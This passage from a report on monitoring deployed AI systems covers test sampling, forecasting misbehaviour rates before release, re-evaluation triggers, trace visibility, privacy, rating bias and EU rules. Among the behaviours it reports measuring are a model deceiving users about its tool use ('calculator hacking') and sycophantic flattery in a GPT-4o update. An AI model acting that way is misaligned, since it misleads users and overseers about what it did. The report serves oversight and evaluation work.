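Taking test prompts from real conversations makes a test more realistic, but the score describes average use only if the prompts are a representative sample. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which test whether a model gives unsafe answers, use conversations that resemble difficult cases from production. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the benchmarks' error rates don't represent average traffic, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. It also warns against comparing scores across system cards, since the policies, graders and data change.

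OpenAI also checked the facts in GPT-5's answers to prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The fast GPT-5 model's claims contained errors 26% less often than GPT-4o's. A model with web access graded the claims and agreed with human graders on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grading model was often right.

If the shop filled its test with disputed damage claims, it would learn more about its assistant's weaknesses but could not use the raw score to estimate how many customers get a correct outcome. It could make that estimate from a deliberately difficult sample if it had recorded how likely each conversation was to be selected and weighted the results accordingly.

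### A test of forecasts against real use

OpenAI has also tested whether evaluation results from before a release predict the model's behaviour afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with the previous model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a replacement. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. The study covered several releases and used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

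The predictions for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the real rates were examined, although the software that produced the predictions had been updated after the release. Earlier releases were examined only in retrospect.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical error of a predicted rate | A factor of 1.5 |
| Correct direction when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests on difficult prompts |
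| Closer than the previous model's rate, all kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 |
| Closer than the previous model's rate, where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 8 of 11 |

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than reusing the previous model's rates did, because many rates had barely changed. The simulation did better where a rate changed a lot, but the researchers could identify those cases only after the release. A developer deciding before release therefore doesn't know which forecast will be more accurate.

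The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In these releases, failing to reproduce the system exactly mattered more than changes in what users asked.

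The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) apply only to traffic like the sample they were based on. The paper warns that new tools, events and seasons can change what people ask, and that its results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The method also can't forecast failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI continues to use tests that look specifically for rare, severe failures.

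Developers without much traffic of their own can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they started from recent ChatGPT traffic.

### Writing re-evaluation triggers

A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires the developer to repeat or withdraw an evaluation. Setting it beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result under the pressure of a launch. Each trigger should name the claim at stake, the assumption behind it, the signal that checks the assumption, a threshold, an action and the person responsible. The shop might start with these four:

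| Claim | Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant handles 88% of conversations correctly | Customers ask about the tested topics in similar proportions | Weekly intent mix, corrected for classifier error | Reweighted score below 85% | Replace the 88% with the new score and label more of the intent that grew | Data analyst |
| The overall score covers all requests | Almost every request belongs to a tested intent | Requests that staff can't match to a tested intent, in a weekly random sample of 200 | 10 | Publish a range, and send such requests to staff until 100 have labels | Support manager |
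| The assistant handles 70% of refund requests correctly | The model, prompt, tools, help pages and refund policy are the same | Version log, page hashes and policy notices | Any change | Check the labels and rerun the 400 refund tests | Release engineer |
| Only verified customers get refunds | An identity check comes before every refund | Refunds without an earlier successful check | 1 | Turn off the refund tool, review recent refunds and retest before turning it on | Payments manager |

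The trigger for the intent mix depends on how far the quality score falls, not on how much traffic shifts. It fires when 12.5% of traffic has moved from billing to refunds. It wouldn't fire even if every billing customer asked about account access instead, because the score would fall by only 2 points. A trigger based on the population stability index would react to both shifts.

The threshold for untested kinds of request has to allow for chance. If the trigger is ten or more such requests in a weekly sample of 200, it will fire in fewer than one week in a hundred when their true share is 2%, and in about 19 weeks out of 20 when it is 8%. The trigger is much less reliable near the threshold, firing only about half the time at a true share of 5%.

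If staff edit the help pages every day, rerunning all the tests after each change may be too expensive. The shop could instead use the saved traces to find the test conversations that use the edited page, and rerun only those. For updates to the system, Abbas and colleagues recommend a constant set of tests and a fresh set of shifted requests. The constant set shows what the update broke, and the fresh set shows how the product handles requests that the old tests don't cover.

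The refund trigger has no tolerance because good results elsewhere don't excuse a refund to the wrong person. For severe harms that can't be priced, Abbas and colleagues set a failure budget, a maximum probability of failure that can't be exceeded whatever the gain in average quality. They say the budget should hold for each affected group. If the identity check failed only for customers who write in Spanish, the average failure rate might stay within the budget while those customers faced a much higher risk.

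Triggers based only on numbers would have been too narrow in the GPT-4o case. A developer can add a written rule that a launch must wait if, say, two expert testers independently report a worrying change in tone. Triggers also cover only failures somebody foresaw. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find unexpected failures from the way users respond. This should work well for mistakes that annoy users, but less well for flattery they enjoy.

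When a trigger fires, the shop may also have to reset its monitoring. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review and suspending a feature as possible responses. Xie also notes that old statistical guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt for the new conditions. If the shop changes its model, for example, last month's abstention rate may no longer be a sensible baseline.

### Comparison with safety cases

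The table of triggers resembles a simple safety case, a document in which operators in fields such as nuclear power and rail argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases link each claim to operating data, and the operator revises the argument when the data contradict it.

A safety case also shows how claims depend on one another, which the shop's table doesn't. The claim that refunds are safe might depend on the identity check, a limit on the amount and a staff review of unusual cases. If the identity check failed, the payments manager could see from the safety case whether the other two protections were enough to keep small refunds running. With only the table, the manager would have to work this out during the incident.

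A safety case also requires the operator to show that the system is safe, so a claim without current evidence is open to challenge. With a trigger, the claim stands until an alarm goes off, so a broken signal can leave an outdated claim in place. The shop can reduce this risk by giving every claim an expiry date and by testing the alarms, for example by issuing a refund without an identity check from a test account to see whether the trigger fires.

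A public change log can partially record such revisions. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had run the original evaluation with a wrong setting. The log shows which scores changed and why. A trigger adds an advance commitment to retest after specified changes.

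## Who can see these signals, and what are they required to do?

The shop's triggers depend on it seeing every step of a request, which it may be able to do if it built the assistant itself. If it rents the assistant from a software company that pays a model developer for each call, each company holds part of the trace, and an outside auditor sees only the answers to its own test requests. The table shows what each party can typically see, though contracts and privacy settings can give each one more or less access.

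| Signal | Model developer | Software company | Shop | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mix | Requests that reach its model | All requests to the assistant | Transcripts or summaries, if the contract includes them | Nothing, because the auditor chooses the requests |
| Retrieval sources | Passages in the prompt | Search queries, results and passages | Edits to its own help pages | Links shown in the answer |
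| Routing | Its own servers and model versions | The model it requested and the name that came back | Usually nothing | Clues in the answers |
| Tool calls | Calls the model asks for, and results sent back to it | Every call and its result | The effect in its own records, such as a refund | Effects on a test account |
| Abstention | The model's refusals | Those, plus blocked requests and handovers | Cases that reach its staff | Refusals of test requests |
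| Latency | Time on its servers | Time for each step | Complaints about slow answers | Total time for test requests |
| Cost | Tokens and its own computing costs | The price of each call | Its monthly bill | Published prices |

Some faults are visible to only one party. During the routing error of 2025, only Anthropic could see which group of servers had handled a request. If the shop's bank rejects a refund that the tool reported as successful, the failure appears only in the shop's financial records. The shop may also have no record of some AI use, because employees can ask AI services work questions from their personal accounts.

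### Where the trace breaks

Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions links the steps of a request by passing a shared identifier from one service to the next. These links usually stop at the model developer's interface. A company that builds its product on the model may log one call that took nine seconds, but it can't see whether the request waited in a queue or went to the wrong servers. Many model developers return their own identifier with each answer. If the company saves it, the developer's engineers can later find their part of the trace.

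OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines separate measurements for each side of this break. The software that calls the model can record token use, total duration and the time until the first piece of the answer arrives. The model's server can record how long it worked on the request. If the caller measured nine seconds and the server three, the other six seconds passed between them, but the software company normally has only the caller's measurement.

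A shared format helps only if everyone uses the same version. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the field for the model's provider, 1.38 added a record for evaluation results, 1.40 added retrieval and cached tokens, and 1.41 added reasoning tokens. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software that already used version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields unless a developer opts in to newer ones. If the software company opts in but its search supplier doesn't, the same information arrives under two names. A chart that counts calls by the old name would then show a drop, even though the product was handling requests as before.

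The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. Their official status there was "Development", and they had no official release as of 21 August. Developers who rely on them should log the version with each trace and expect to translate between versions.

### What practitioners told NIST

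NIST AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, includes fragmented logs among the many problems that practitioners raised. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants from companies, universities and testing organizations. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring.

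| Category | Question | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refund requests handled correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and are its answers good? | Customers who misunderstand an answer |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Messages that try to trick it into paying a refund |
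| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Whether customers learn that they are talking to an AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether one group of customers gets worse outcomes |

Most of the signals in this report belong to the first two categories, as do several of the problems practitioners described. Participants asked how to set a baseline and what thresholds should trigger a review. They said they lacked reliable reference answers, and according to one of the papers, correct labels for live traffic often arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. Logs were hard to combine when parts of a system ran in different places. The report also lists underused telemetry, the data running software sends about itself, but supports this only with one remark that people should think harder about what they can learn about usage from such data.

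Some obstacles were commercial. One participant said developers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Another said each use needs its own metrics, which makes it hard to build monitoring into a shared platform. The software company behind the shop's assistant would face this problem if it also served a clinic, because it would need one alarm for refunds issued without an identity check and another for missed drug allergies.

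The report records practitioners' views and tests no method. It therefore doesn't show how often a missing baseline let a fault go unnoticed, or whether better logs would have revealed it. The organizers invited the participants of the two smaller workshops, and the quotations come from notes, not recordings. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues suggest that the topic may be underexplored. The comparison is rough because they counted individual statements in the workshops but whole papers in the literature. The literature search ended in June 2025, before most of the studies of routing, retrieval and coding agents described in earlier sections.

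### Privacy and rare failures

OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data in it, but usually have to read the prompt and reply to understand a bad answer. The prompt and reply may contain a customer's address, bank details or reason for returning a medical product.

Removing names doesn't fully solve this problem. According to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, the times and details of an agent's actions could identify its user. For example, anyone with access to the shop's sales records could probably work out who returned a particular kettle at 14:07 on 3 March. Privacy law and promises to business customers may also prevent the software company from passing its logs to the model developer or an auditor.

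Developers can protect users by publishing only totals, as Clio does when it discards small clusters, or by deleting conversations after a short time. Both methods hide rare failures. Suppose the shop has 20,000 conversations a month and a fault affects one in 10,000, or two a month. If an analysis tool shows only groups of at least 50 conversations, it would need 25 months of logs to show this fault. If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days, the tool would never show it. A customer might also notice a missing refund only on the next bank statement, after the shop has deleted the trace. Limits on access can slow an investigation even when the data still exist, as Anthropic found in 2025.

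The shop could delete most text after 30 days and keep a short, text-free record of each request for longer, with the model version, tool calls and outcome. If a customer complained after two months, the shop could use these records to see how many other requests were handled the same way, but not what the assistant had misunderstood. The records would still need protection, because a precise time and a refund amount can identify someone.

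Keeping the full text of a random 1% of conversations would help the shop measure common problems, but a fault that occurs twice a month would appear in that sample only about once every four years. To investigate rare faults, the shop also has to keep the conversations that led to an error or a complaint. It should store these separately so that the random sample stays representative.

### Why ratings mislead

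Ratings and complaints can reveal failures that no other signal detects, but they come only from people who chose to respond. A participant in the NIST workshops said that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Other users may not know they can report a problem, or may find it too much trouble.

Suppose the assistant handles 9,000 of 10,000 conversations well and 1,000 badly. If 2% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the shop gets 180 good ratings and 200 bad ones. About 53% of the ratings are bad, although only 10% of the conversations went badly.

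This bias would matter less for tracking changes if it stayed constant, but a small change to the page can alter it. If the shop adds a friendly request for a rating and 6% of satisfied customers now respond, the shop gets 540 good ratings and the same 200 bad ones. The share of bad ratings falls to 27%, about half its previous level, even though the assistant hasn't improved.

Ratings also miss mistakes that customers don't notice, such as an outdated return period, and mistakes that please them, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The shop can use ratings and complaints to discover new kinds of failure, but staff have to label a random sample of all conversations to estimate how common those failures are.

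### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put them on the market under their own name, to monitor those systems after release. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as in employment and law enforcement, and safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about refunds would probably not be high-risk. However, chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site on the law.

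Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. It must use the data to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from the organizations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, or from elsewhere. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, but the article doesn't specify any signals or thresholds.

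The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, which the amendment left in place for Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Start of the main rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses |
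| 2 August 2028 | Start of the main rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Article 72 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet because the postponed rules include the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. Most duties of deployers are postponed too.

Systems already on the market when the main rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A provider that relies on the exemption will need a good record of changes to its system, since a new model or set of tools might end the exemption. The exemption doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as significant. A change in what users ask wouldn't normally count, because it doesn't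 change the design.

The European Union also gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, wider powers over many products made by the developer of the underlying model, and over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep data needed to check compliance. It could therefore obtain internal records that an ordinary auditor never sees.

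### The code of practice for models

Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to follow them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers who don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

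The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models that could cause very large-scale harm, for example by helping with serious cyberattacks. Before release, the developer must explain in a report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. These conditions resemble the shop's re-evaluation triggers.

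The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument. The examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a serious incident, and evidence that earlier tests no longer apply to real use. Two other examples closely match the changes described in earlier sections:

- The model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
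- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies build it into different kinds of product.

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must complete a full new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases, it must do so within a "reasonable amount of time". It must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. The code sets no numerical threshold for "materially". The growth in personal advice that OpenAI described after the GPT-4o update might count as a change in use, but only if it affected one of the large-scale risks.

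The code also gives some outside auditors more access than the first table suggests. Unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, the developer must let enough independent evaluators test it for free. They can use the most capable version, read its reasoning where available and test the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't get access to users' conversations, so they could find out what the model can do but not how often people ask it to do those things.

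The model developer may not know this either. Rao and colleagues cite a study of transparency among model developers, which found that developers can't tell how customers use a model unless the companies that build products with it monitor that use and report what they learn. If the software company behind the shop's assistant gave it control over payments, the model developer might see new tool names in the prompts, but would need the software company to explain what those tools can do.
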